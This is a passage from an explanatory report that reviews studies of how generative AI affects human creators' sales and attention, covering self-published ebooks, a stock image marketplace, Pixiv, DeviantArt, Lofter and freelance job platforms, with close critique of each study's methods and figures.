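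Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for signs that Kindle Unlimited makes dilution worse. They compared genres where many novels are available on the service with genres where fewer are, allowing for the month and the amount of AI text in each genre. Novels with no AI text outsold AI-heavy ones in both sets of genres, but where Kindle Unlimited is more common, their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue.

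The comparison covers only six genres, because the researchers left out those in the middle, and genres differ in many ways besides their use of Kindle Unlimited. The researchers also know only whether a novel was available on the service, not how much subscribers read it. A simpler explanation is that subscribers are more willing to try an unknown author because it costs them nothing extra. That would help AI-heavy novels sell, but it wouldn't show how much income human authors lost.

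The sales data also don't distinguish Kindle Unlimited loans from ordinary purchases, and the researchers calculate revenue by multiplying every unit by the book's price. If the units include loans, a borrowed $5 novel counts as $5 of revenue, although its author might get only $1.25. The study's revenue figures are therefore a rough guide to authors' incomes.

### Why do ratings show no loss?

Reimers and Waldfogel found little sign of harm to human authors. In their data, the number of books with no detected AI text stayed about the same from year to year, as did the typical number of reader ratings they received.

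Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT were not crowded out, at least in eight small Amazon subcategories. The economists counted books there by authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022, and allowed for the way authors' output usually changes over a career. Output was stable from 2020 to mid-2023, then rose above that level from 2024.

Authors can publish more while earning less per book. An author who publishes 20 percent more novels, each earning 17 percent less, does more work for almost the same total income (1.20 × 0.83 = 0.996). Some authors may be writing more because each book earns less. Others may be using AI themselves, since about a tenth of established authors' recent books contained AI text.

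Much of the apparent conflict over readership comes from the choice of average. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures describe the typical book. In the sales study, the median (typical) novel with no AI text lost only 4.6 percent, a change too small to notice in Reimers and Waldfogel's chart of ratings. The 17 percent fall is in the mean, which depends heavily on the more successful books. Both results can be right if readership held steady for the typical human-written book but fell for stronger sellers.

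The two studies also cover different books and years. Reimers and Waldfogel include traditionally published ebooks and nonfiction in all 30 of Amazon's categories, so their average could hide a loss confined to self-published crime and romance. Their comparison starts in 2020. The sales panel starts in 2023, so it can't show whether that was an unusually good year.

Differences in how the studies detect AI also matter. If successful authors use small amounts of AI, their books will often count as human in Reimers and Waldfogel's scan of short previews but not in the sales study's scan of whole books. That would make human-written books appear to do better in the ratings data. The decline is smaller, at 12 percent, when no-AI and light-AI novels are combined, which fits this explanation.

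Some self-published novelists are therefore probably earning less, particularly in the genres where AI-heavy novels sell best. It is unclear how large the loss is and how much of it AI caused. The evidence does not support the claim that human authors in general earn 17 percent less.

### What authors report

Two of the best-known surveys of authors' incomes came too early to show the effect of AI-made ebooks. In 2022 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, found that authors who spend most of their working time writing earned a median of £7,000 a year from it, down from £12,330 in 2006. Their incomes were therefore falling long before AI could write a novel. In the United States, full-time authors surveyed by the Authors Guild reported median earnings of $20,000 from books and related work in 2022.

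More recent surveys include questions about AI. In early 2024, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators who answered a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, said they had already lost work to generative AI. In the University of Cambridge's 2025 survey, 39 percent of novelists said AI had already reduced their income, in some cases because they had lost other work that supported their fiction. Losing a translation or copywriting job to AI is substitution, which would happen even if nobody uploaded AI-written novels to Amazon.

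Authors choose whether to answer these surveys, and those who have lost money or feel strongly about AI have more reason to respond. But authors who have already given up writing may never see the questionnaire. Respondents also have to judge why their income fell. Holloway mentions the self-published author Jess Michaels, who reports that sales fell sharply as ChatGPT improved. Royalty statements can confirm a drop like that, but they don't show whether the missing readers chose AI books, other human authors or no book at all.

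## What happened when a stock image marketplace admitted AI images?

In December 2022, one large stock image marketplace announced that it would accept AI images in some parts of its catalogue and bar them from others. Goldberg and Lam compared what happened in the two parts. The split provides something closer to an experiment than the ebook market does, because AI text reached every category of ebook at around the same time and left no AI-free part for comparison.

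### One rule, two kinds of market

The platform, which the researchers don't name, sells businesses, bloggers and journalists monthly subscriptions that let them use a set number of images. The artist gets 33 percent of the net price per image. On a plan that costs $30 a month for 10 images, the artist earns about $1 a month for each image the buyer uses. The platform kept charging the same price for all images when AI images arrived, so people selling AI images couldn't undercut photographers.

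Under the new rule, sellers had to label any image they made even partly with AI. They also couldn't use AI for "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news, mainly because the platform was worried about copyright. The rule took effect six months after the platform announced it.

Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 keywords, of which 395 were brands such as Starbucks and Chanel. The brand keywords returned mostly editorial images, so they served as the comparison group. The other keywords, such as "tennis ball", were open to AI images. Before the change, about ten artists a month added new images to a typical market in both groups.

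The method is difference-in-differences, and the equation is short:

ln(Y + 1) = market effect + month effect + β₁ (months 1–6) + β₂ (month 7 onward)

Y is an outcome such as the number of new images. The market effect accounts for permanent differences between keywords, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects the whole platform at once. The two β terms apply only to markets open to AI. β converts to a percentage change of e^β − 1, so a β of 0.786 means an increase of 119 percent relative to the brand markets.

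### How cheap images could shrink a market

The congestion described earlier comes from Goldberg and Lam's model of such a market. In it, each producer makes an image with AI, makes one without it, or stays out of the market, depending on the cost of each method and the chance of a sale. Buyers search only if they expect it to be worth the effort. Those who search look at one image at random and buy it if they like it enough.

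Buyers are attracted to the platform by a large selection and a good chance of finding a suitable image. AI images always enlarge the selection, but if they are unappealing, they reduce that chance.

In a simplified example, a marketplace has 1,000 potential buyers. At first, a quarter of searches succeed and the selection attracts another 6 percent of buyers, so 25 + 6 = 31 percent of buyers search. AI images then double the catalogue, which raises the share attracted by the selection to 12 percent, while the number of human-made images stays the same.

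| Case | Chance a buyer likes an AI image | Average chance of success | Buyers who search | Sales | Sales per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 25% | 310 | 78 | – |
| AI images much more appealing | 45% | 35% | 470 | 165 | up 6% |
| AI images equally appealing | 25% | 25% | 370 | 93 | down 40% |
| AI images slightly less appealing | 20% | 22.5% | 345 | 78 | down 50% |
| AI images much less appealing | 5% | 15% | 270 | 41 | down 74% |

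In the last row, the market is congested, and total sales fall by nearly half. In the "equally appealing" row, the market grows but each image is less likely to sell. In the full model, producers also respond to their chances of making a sale. When sales per image fall, those with the highest costs leave, and if AI is cheap enough, nobody makes images without it.

### More images, more sales, fewer human artists

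Goldberg and Lam's paper from May 2025 found an expanding market in which human artists lost ground. A year later, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave revised estimates with the same overall pattern:

| Change relative to the barred markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
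| Artists making them | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

Goldberg doesn't explain the revisions. Part of the apparent gap comes from arithmetic. The introduction to the 2025 paper gives increases of 78 percent for images and 39 percent for sales, which are values of β read directly as percentages. Converting them properly gives the 119 and 48 percent in the table. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the unconverted figures.

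In the 2026 sales figures, total sales rise from a base of 100, all of human-made images, to 182, of which 72 are human-made images and 110 are AI images. If every lost human sale went to an AI image, 28 of the 110 AI sales, or about a quarter, replaced human ones, and the other 82 expanded the market.

By the same arithmetic, AI images made up about 64 percent of new images and 60 percent of sales. Ebooks were very different, with AI titles making up 53 percent of releases in 2025 but only about 12 percent of projected usage. A decorative picture for a blog post may be easier for AI to make than a book people want to read.

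The number of human artists fell by 29 percent and their combined sales fell by 28 percent, so average sales per artist hardly changed (72 ÷ 71). Their combined uploads fell by only 15 percent, so each remaining artist uploaded about 20 percent more images on average (85 ÷ 71) for roughly the same sales. Some of the artists who left may still be selling, because a photographer who switches entirely to AI is no longer counted as a human artist.

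According to the abstract, the sales rate for human-made images, meaning the share of a month's new images that sell, also fell by 5 percent, compared with a 28 percent drop in sales. Sales can fall both because artists upload fewer images and because each image is less likely to sell. The 5 percent is probably a drop in percentage points, since the 2025 version reported a drop of 5.6 percentage points. Before AI, 24 percent of new images sold in the markets that later opened to it. With a drop of 5 points, a photographer who uploaded 100 images would have gone from 24 sales to about 19, a loss of a fifth.

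### What counts as a sale

Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times. They assumed that an image that sold did so in its first month, and counted it once. They argue that this is roughly accurate because buyers want images nobody else has used. But they also quote an artist who compares the platform to a shop where "the most popular items get the premium shelf space". If popular images sell hundreds of times, the number of images sold at least once is a poor measure of income.

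The measure also leaves out lost sales of older images. A photograph from 2015 that sold in 2016 still counts as sold, even if AI images have since ended its sales. If a blogger licenses a new AI picture of a tennis ball instead of that photograph, the study records one more AI sale and no human loss, so a replacement looks like market expansion. This gap is serious because dilution is largely about what happens to works already on sale.

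The researchers also did not observe individual buyers, so the extra sales could come from new customers or from existing subscribers using more of the images their plan allows. Extra use by existing subscribers would bring the platform no more subscription money.

### When artists and buyers move between markets

The comparison is valid only if, without AI, the other markets would have followed the same trends as the brand markets. The two groups did follow similar trends before the announcement, which gives this assumption some support. But 82 percent of new images sold in the brand markets, more than three times the rate in the others.

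Artists and buyers can also move between the markets open to AI images and those that bar them. Suppose each group of markets gets 100 new human-made images a month, and AI competition leads photographers to switch 10 images from tennis balls, an open market, to Starbucks cups, a barred one. The open markets now get 90 and the barred ones 110. The comparison shows an 18 percent drop (90 ÷ 110), although the open markets lost only 10 percent and the platform's total did not change. Buyers' moves can cause errors in either direction. For example, if buyers choose an AI image of a coffee cup over a Starbucks photograph, sales in the comparison group fall, and human artists in the open markets seem to do better than they did.

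Goldberg and Lam tried to limit the effect of buyers and artists switching between markets by giving more weight to brand markets whose images looked least like those in each open market. In the 2025 version of their paper, this reduced the estimated drop in new human-made images from 20 to 13 percent. Sales of human-made images appear to fall by 15 percent instead of 32, though the table's columns for this test are mislabeled. The losses remain, but they may be only half as large. The check accounts for switching by buyers better than switching by artists, because someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball won't buy one of a Starbucks storefront, but a photographer can take both.

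The estimate that a quarter of AI sales replaced human ones depends heavily on such choices. This table repeats the calculation, again from a base of 100 human sales, using several of the 2025 estimates:

| Estimate | Total sales | Human-made | AI | Share of AI sales that replaced human ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 182 | 72 | 110 | 25% |
| 2025, main estimate | 148 | 68 | 79 | 40% |
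| 2025, more weight on dissimilar brand markets | 160 | 85 | 76 | 20% |
| 2025, markets matched on earlier images, artists and sales | 126 | 62 | 64 | 60% |
| 2025, sales spread over the months when images usually sell | 113 | 66 | 47 | 72% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The percentages are also averages across keywords, so applying them to a single total is only approximate. In every version, human artists lose sales and the market grows, but the share of AI sales taken from human artists could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly three-quarters.

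Sales of human-made images were already 13 percent lower in the first six months after the announcement, before the platform put the rule into effect, so buyers can't have been choosing AI images on any scale by then. Some artists may have left because they disliked the policy or expected to lose out, and others may have objected to AI companies training on their work. The researchers searched artists' forums for farewell posts and found none, but they did find complaints such as "how can we compete?"

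Finally, by 2023 buyers could also make their own pictures with tools such as Midjourney. A generated picture can replace a stock photograph of a tennis ball, but not a news site's photograph of a real Starbucks. If many buyers made their own pictures, sales of ordinary images would have fallen relative to editorial ones even if the platform had never admitted AI work. Goldberg and Lam think few buyers did this, because they come to the platform for images with clear legal rights. If they are wrong, part of the loss to human creators came from AI images made outside the marketplace.

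### Did the weaker artists leave?

Average quality rose by 10 percent overall and by 2 percent for human-made images, according to the 2026 estimates. "Quality" here means resemblance to images that used to sell. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam converted each image into more than a thousand numbers describing its content and style, then trained a model on these numbers and the image's search tags to predict which images had sold before AI arrived. The model would rank a sold image above an unsold one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

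A picture can score well on this measure and still annoy buyers. The model was trained on photographs and drawings, so it would not have learned to penalize mistakes typical of AI, such as a hand with six fingers. An AI image that closely imitates popular stock photography will score highly almost by definition.

The increase for human-made images has several possible explanations. Waikar quotes Goldberg's view that "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." In that case, the increase would come from a change in which artists remain, without any artist improving.

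The timing in the 2025 version supports him, because quality rose in the first six months, just as artists were leaving. The quality of the human-made images that people bought did not clearly change afterward, as one would expect if the missing images had rarely sold anyway. Goldberg and Lam's gloomier explanation for that result is that AI images made the best human work harder to find.

A rise in market concentration suggests that some successful artists left too. The researchers measured concentration with a standard index that runs from near zero, when many sellers have small shares, to 10,000, when one seller has the whole market. The index for human-made images averaged about 1,400, and AI's arrival raised it by 539. It would barely have changed if only artists with hardly any sales had left.

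Some "human" images may also be unlabeled AI images. People and software check uploads to the platform, and it suspends the accounts of sellers it catches, which should limit mislabeling. But a German contributor to Adobe's stock image site complained in *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* (2025) that countless AI pictures still appeared when the filter was set to exclude them. This was one person judging by eye, in a later period than most of the study covers. If mislabeling was common earlier, human work fell by more than the estimates show.

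Goldberg and Lam have also become less positive about AI's effect on variety. In 2025 they emphasized that AI images added new kinds of pictures. In a 2026 abstract, Goldberg says that the AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, and that human artists have responded by moving into niches.

### Niche subjects and pictures of people

The 2025 version splits the markets in two ways: by size, with the dividing line at 374 images before AI, and by whether the pictures mostly show people. Converting its estimates to percentages gives these changes:

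| Type of market | All new images | New human-made images | All sales | Human-made sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |
| Mostly without people | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |
| Mostly with people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |

Goldberg and Lam's warning that small, niche markets are "particularly at risk" fits only the sales rate of human-made images, which fell by 7.2 points in small markets and 4.2 points in large ones. Human artists' output and sales both fell further in the large markets. AI images took over a larger share of new work in small markets, but mainly because so many arrived.

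Total sales in small markets grew by 63 percent, which suggests that buyers had wanted more pictures of obscure subjects and that high production costs had been keeping these markets small.

Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognizable in a picture, which complicates AI images of people because a generated face may resemble someone real. Hiring models is also expensive, so AI saves more money on these pictures. The researchers think the release requirement helped human artists stand out, and point out that fewer of them stopped making pictures of people. But although human artists kept producing more of these pictures, their sales fell by almost the same proportion with or without people in the picture.

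### Adobe Stock since the study

Adobe Stock is one of the few stock image sites that accept AI images from contributors, according to the photography website Shotkit. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images there in May 2023, or 2.5 percent of the total, and 313 million in April 2025, or 48 percent. Adobe disputes the share, but its statement to PetaPixel gave no other figure.

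Kneschke's figures also imply that the number of non-AI images grew from roughly 330 million to 342 million in those two years. That is about 6 million a year, compared with an average of about 17 million a year over the site's first two decades. Human artists seem to have added far fewer images than before, although deletions could also explain the slower growth, and the estimate is imprecise because the 2023 percentage is rounded.

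The AI share may have levelled off since. An answer in the Adobe forum thread *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025) still put it at about 48 percent in October 2025. The same answer gave a figure of more than 434 million for other "assets", many more than Kneschke's 342 million images, so the figure may include videos and other files.

Like magazine editors, Adobe's reviewers struggled to keep up with submissions. In early 2025 the site was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month, Kneschke says, and the wait for approval grew from a few days to more than two months in some cases. Photographers reported mass rejections for "similar content". One said their acceptance rate had fallen from 95 percent to 20 percent or less. In May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits based partly on each contributor's past acceptance rate and sales, which presumably makes it harder for newcomers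 to build a portfolio.

Little public data exists on what contributors now earn. In *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, Wolff (2025) explains that image libraries generally pay contributors a percentage of each license, so contributors' income depends on how many licenses sell and at what price. She argues that unreliable output and uncertain legal rights would keep AI tools from replacing the industry.

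In Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an executive said the traditional stock business had declined more steeply than expected and that customers were choosing between stock images and generative AI. MarketBeat, a financial news site, puts that business at about $450 million. It declined despite the growth the study found in the number of images sold, although sales may also have fallen for reasons other than AI. Adobe can make up some of the loss through subscriptions to Firefly, its AI image generator, but a photographer earns no license fee when a customer generates a picture instead.

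Other companies have tried to keep AI images out of their catalogues while selling AI tools. Getty Images banned AI-generated uploads in September 2022. Shutterstock offers its own image generator, and Wolff cites a report that the generator helped the company earn more than $100 million. A ban on uploads can prevent dilution of a catalogue, but it can't stop buyers from making their own pictures. The customer who started the Adobe forum thread had canceled a free trial because most of the images were AI-generated and the customer could make those at home without paying $30 a month.

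## Do illustrators post less when AI images arrive?

Stock photographers earn money when a buyer licenses a picture, but illustrators on sites such as Pixiv and DeviantArt mostly show their work for free and need an audience before they can earn much. After AI images arrived, many of these illustrators posted less than comparable artists. Some may have lost viewers to AI images, which would be the same kind of crowd-out found in stock images. Others may have stopped posting in protest because AI companies were using their work or the site seemed to welcome AI.

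### How attention becomes income

Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, describe how its artists earn money from viewers. Some sell monthly subscriptions to extra work, through Pixiv's own service Fanbox or a rival such as Patreon. Others draw pictures to order or sell printed books. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, reports that artists on DeviantArt can also sell high-resolution downloads and ready-made character designs, and that games companies recruit there.

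Viewers on Pixiv can bookmark a picture to save it to their collection. A bookmark earns the artist nothing directly, but someone who saves a picture may later subscribe to the artist or commission work. Most people who post there aren't running a business. Only 2.3 percent of established illustrators linked to a shop or subscription page in at least half of their posts.

Pixiv earns money from advertising, premium accounts and a 10 percent commission on subscriptions and paid requests. It can therefore gain from AI images that bring in visitors, even if human artists get less of those visitors' attention.

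### Pixiv after NovelAI

On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at anime-style pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of new comics. These figures rely on labels that artists must add themselves, though Pixiv also runs detection software and users report suspicious pictures.

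Comics were less exposed because a character's hair and clothes have to stay the same from panel to panel. NovelAI could draw a character playing the guitar, but the guitar and the shirt changed when Kim and colleagues repeated the request.

Newcomers made most of the AI pictures. Those who mainly used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Fewer than one in 200 established illustrators switched mostly to AI.

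Kim and colleagues used this difference in exposure to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists in a difference-in-differences analysis. All of them had posted before the launch. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists', with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 15 percent. For an average illustrator, that is roughly one fewer picture every six months.

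Attention fell much further, with new bookmarks per illustration dropping by 28.5 to 32.4 percent relative to comics, depending on how the researchers allowed for a picture's age. Their method compares each picture with itself before and after the launch, so this estimate comes from pictures already on the site in October 2022. It is good evidence about the dilution of older works, which Goldberg and Lam's stock image data could not show. But pictures get nearly half of their bookmarks in their first month, and the estimate doesn't directly measure how new human-made pictures did.

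Wei and Tyson (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, counted works on Pixiv without a comparison group. The number of new works a week rose by more than 50 percent between October 2022 and May 2023, but views and comments did not rise to match. By April 2023, AI pictures were receiving 32 percent of the bookmarks on new works. If total bookmarks were also flat, human artists' new pictures were getting about a third fewer bookmarks than before, close to the loss that Kim and colleagues found for older pictures.

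### Who cut back, and where

The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, reduced their uploads by about 15 percent, while the least active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, but their data can't show whether artists used it this way.

They also report a larger fall among commercial illustrators than among the rest, 14.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent, with each group measured against comic artists of the same type. The gap arises because commercial comic artists' uploads grew by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists' after the launch, while commercial illustrators' uploads grew, by the same estimates, by about 6 percent relative to other illustrators'. So illustrators who sold their work did not cut back more than those who didn't, and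 the increase among commercial comic artists may have had nothing to do with AI.

If AI pictures were taking viewers away, artists who drew the subjects most popular with AI users should have lost the most. Much of the work on Pixiv is fan art of characters from games, comics and television series. Kim and colleagues calculated an index for each franchise by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations newcomers posted after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. If fans had posted 1,000 pictures a month and newcomers then added 300 AI pictures a month, the index would be 0.3. The index was highest for the game *Genshin Impact*, for original characters and for the *Fate* series. Pokémon, which the researchers often use as an example, was among the franchises with a lower index.

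Bookmarks fell much more where the index was higher. Based on the fitted trend, illustrations from a franchise with an index of 0.5 would lose about 45 percent more of their bookmarks than those from a franchise with no AI pictures. For uploads, the difference is only about 7 percent and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.075).

AI posts may not have caused all of this pattern. NovelAI's customers could also make pictures for themselves, and they probably did so most for the same characters that AI users posted most. Illustrators of those characters would then lose viewers to privately made pictures as well as to AI posts on Pixiv, and the index would be high in both cases, so it can't separate the two effects.

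Some illustrators seem to have moved away from crowded subjects. Pixiv artists attach tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform" so that people can find their work. Among the 15 percent of illustrators whose usual tags AI users had adopted most, the most crowded tags fell from about 20 percent of their tags to about 18 percent. Other illustrators used those tags slightly more. The illustrators whose franchises were most crowded also branched out slightly. The number of franchises they drew each month rose by an average of 0.06 relative to other illustrators, or about one extra franchise for every 17 artists.

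These small changes could be partly regression to the mean. Kim and colleagues chose the exposed artists by what they had drawn before the launch, and people picked for an unusually high figure tend to move back toward the average anyway. Artists may also change their tags without changing what they draw.

### Are comic artists a fair comparison?

Illustrators' and comic artists' uploads followed similar trends before NovelAI, and both groups faced the same changes to the site, so comic artists are a reasonable, though imperfect, comparison group.

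About a fifth of the comic artists also posted a lot of illustrations, so AI affected them too, and the true effect on illustrators may be larger than 10 percent. The estimate also leaves out uploads lost when artists quit, because Kim and colleagues follow each artist only until their last post. An illustrator who quit for good in November 2022 drops out of the data instead of counting as zero uploads in later months.

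Other problems could make the effect look too large. If viewers tired of AI illustrations turned to comics, the comparison would overstate the loss of bookmarks, just as photographers' moves into barred markets could distort the stock image results. Comics may also have been recovering from the pandemic. In August 2022, Japan's largest fair for self-published comics held its first summer event since Covid, and bookmarks for comics and illustrations briefly diverged.

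Wei and Tyson found that artists with older accounts stayed about as active as before, which suggests that established artists did not leave in large numbers in the first few months. This is compatible with a 10 percent fall in illustrators' posts relative to comic artists', because illustrators could have posted as much as ever while comic artists posted more. The number of new human artists fell by about 4 percent between early 2022 and early 2023.

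### Artists who left in protest

DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. Its announcement, *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, said artists should be able to say whether their work could be used in outside AI datasets. But Lin reports that, by default, DeviantArt made every artwork on the site available as training data for DreamUp. Artists protested, and two days later the company changed the default.

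Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewelry, dolls and other crafts. DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none of them used AI. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists published 21 percent fewer works relative to the craft artists. Other versions of the comparison show drops of 10 to 19 percent.

Of these artists, 1,467 also posted on Instagram. Among them, digital artists' uploads to DeviantArt fell by 24 percent, but their Instagram uploads fell by only 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Artists giving up because of AI competition would probably post less on both sites, so this looks more like a reaction to DeviantArt. The Instagram estimate is imprecise, though, and the true fall could be as large as 18 percent.

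Lin also found no clear loss of attention, unlike on Pixiv. Views per picture hardly changed relative to crafts, but that estimate is even less precise and can't rule out a drop of about a quarter.

In summer 2020, before AI pictures were common, the free stock photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its images as a dataset for AI research. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, found that photographers whose pictures were in the dataset then uploaded about 37 percent less than others. They can't have been losing many viewers to AI images in 2020, so some creators evidently withdraw when their work becomes training data. Professionals cut back the most. The effect grew after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, so fear of competition may have added to it.

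In early 2023, two Chinese art sites took opposite positions on AI. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on February 22, and on March 6 Lofter launched a tool that made profile pictures from text prompts. Lofter said it had not trained the tool on users' work, but artists were furious, and by March 8 the company had taken it offline. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists then posted less on Lofter and more on Graffiti Kingdom.

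The size of the change depends heavily on the method. These percentages come from the estimates in their online appendix, *Platform AI Policies*:

| Months after the announcement | Lofter, using logarithms | Lofter, using upload counts | Graffiti Kingdom, using logarithms | Graffiti Kingdom, using upload counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −9% | −23% | +2% | +19% |
| Second | −16% | −45% | +1% | +13% |
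| Third | −16% | −44% | +1% (not significant) | −7% (not significant) |

Most registered artists post nothing in a typical month. The logarithmic method averages over all of them, including those with no uploads to cut, while the count-based method gives more weight to frequent posters. Both methods show a change in the same direction for the first two months. On Lofter, uploads were still lower six months later, long after the tool had gone. It is less clear how long the increase at Graffiti Kingdom lasted. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, puts it at about two months, but one test in the appendix shows a small increase for all six months.

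The researchers compared artists with others who had joined the same site a few months earlier, matching them by length of membership. The comparison figures therefore come from earlier dates, so anything else that changed in spring 2023 could affect the result. A general slump in Chinese online art wouldn't explain why uploads rose on one site and fell on the other. Some artists may have moved to other sites, since those who used several cut back more on Lofter.

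Huang and colleagues conclude that artists were responding to what each decision seemed to imply about their future on the site. Only 7 percent of the complaints they analyzed were about Lofter's tool itself, according to the Marketing Science Institute. The rest were mainly about being replaced, poor-quality AI art and copyright. But an artist who leaves for fear of being replaced is also reacting to competition, just in advance. The study shows that artists can start posting less before AI images flood a site, not that they were indifferent to losing their audience.

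### Protest or competition on Pixiv?

Protest could explain part of the 10 percent fall in uploads on Pixiv. Illustrators had more reason than comic artists to resent NovelAI, because it could imitate their work better. Pixiv also decided in late October 2022 to allow AI images, with labels and an optional filter, which some artists may have taken as a sign that the site was not on their side. The larger fall among the most prolific illustrators is also consistent with protest, since professionals on Unsplash and popular artists on Lofter reacted most strongly too.

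Wei and Tyson report that some artists left Pixiv in May 2023 to protest what they saw as abuse of AI, and that Pixiv then banned AI work from Fanbox and prohibited imitations of a particular artist's style. However, Kim and colleagues' analysis ends in March, so these departures can't have caused their result.

Protest is a much weaker explanation for the loss of bookmarks. When an artist stops posting, viewers can still save the pictures already on the site. Protest could reduce bookmarks indirectly, because new pictures draw people to an artist's older ones, and artists who leave also stop bookmarking other people's work. But a 10 percent fall in uploads is unlikely to reduce new bookmarks on older pictures by 30 percent. Protest also does little to explain why bookmarks fell most in the franchises with the most AI pictures.

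Changing tags and drawing new characters look more like attempts to keep an audience than like protest, though that evidence is weak. Neither lost attention nor protest explains why the least active half of illustrators uploaded more. Competition from AI pictures probably caused most of the lost attention on Pixiv. Lost attention and protest could both have contributed to the fall in uploads, in unknown proportions.

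### Uploads and bookmarks aren't earnings

None of these studies measured what artists earned. An illustrator who posts fewer free pictures may be spending the time on paid commissions or showing new work only on subscriber-only pages, where AI companies can't easily collect it. Uploads would then fall while income held steady or rose. Artists also sell through several sites, so even complete records from Pixiv would miss some of their income.

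Losing bookmarks is a more worrying sign for income, but income could take time to fall. Suppose an illustrator has 100 subscribers, loses a tenth of them every month and gains 10 new ones, so the total stays at 100. If attention falls by 30 percent and the illustrator gains only seven new subscribers a month, the total will be about 86 after six months and will eventually settle at 70. Kim and colleagues' data end six months after the launch, so even if they included this illustrator's subscriber numbers, they would show only about half of the eventual loss.

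The closest thing to earnings data is Lin's check of what 252 DeviantArt artists charged for high-resolution downloads. Those prices didn't clearly change after DreamUp arrived. But artists set the prices themselves, and the number of buyers could have changed even if the prices didn't.

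## Have freelancers lost work to AI?

Freelance platforms record paid work, which the art sites mostly don't. On Amazon or a stock image site, someone makes the work first and then waits for a buyer. On platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client chooses one. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes the clients on Freelancer.com as ranging from individuals with a small personal project to large companies looking for cheaper labor. Because freelancers are chosen before they do the work, bids can pile up on these platforms but unsold work can't.

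AI can reduce a freelancer's income in three ways. Clients may use AI to do the work themselves and post fewer jobs (substitution). More people may bid for each job (dilution), because AI helps them attempt unfamiliar work and writes their application letters, which also makes the letters a weaker sign of ability. Prices may also fall because the work takes less time.

In a hypothetical market, clients post 100 jobs a month at $100 each and receive 1,000 bids. One writer sends 20 of those bids and wins two jobs on average:

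| What changes | Jobs | Bids | Price | This writer earns | All freelancers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 | $100 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Clients do 20 of the jobs with AI | 80 | 1,000 | $100 | $160 | $8,000 |
| Other freelancers send 250 more bids | 100 | 1,250 | $100 | $160 | $10,000 |
| Prices fall by a fifth | 100 | 1,000 | $80 | $160 | $8,000 |

The writer loses $40 in every case, so we can't tell from one freelancer's earnings which of these happened. If the cause is more bidders, freelancers as a group lose nothing, because the money goes to other freelancers. If the cause is lower prices, the writer still earns as much per hour as before, provided AI also makes the work a fifth faster.

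### Fewer jobs for writers

Counting the jobs that clients post is the most direct way to check whether AI is replacing freelancers. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted posts on a large, unnamed platform. They compared writing, software and engineering jobs with data entry, video and audio jobs, which they expected ChatGPT to affect less. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group fell by 21 percent relative to the second.

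*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, draws on about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. It reports relative falls of 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development, and 10 percent for engineering.

Job posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17 percent after image generators came out, but this result is less reliable than the one for writing. The researchers averaged logarithms across countries and weeks, so a country with a few posts a week counts as much as one with hundreds. In their data, image work grew from 27.6 to 30.2 percent of all posts, while the comparison group grew from 12.2 to 13.5 percent. By that measure, image work lost only about 1 percent relative to the comparison group. The same calculation for writing gives a loss of 29 percent, close to the published figure.

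*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 groups of skills. It labeled 12 groups "substitutable", meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as a freelancer. Posts for these groups, mostly kinds of writing and translation, fell by 25 percent relative to posts for skills that ChatGPT could barely help with.

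Substitutable posts fell by only 7 percent, and the rest of the gap came from growth in the comparison group. The 25 percent figure is right only if writing and translation posts would have grown similarly without AI.

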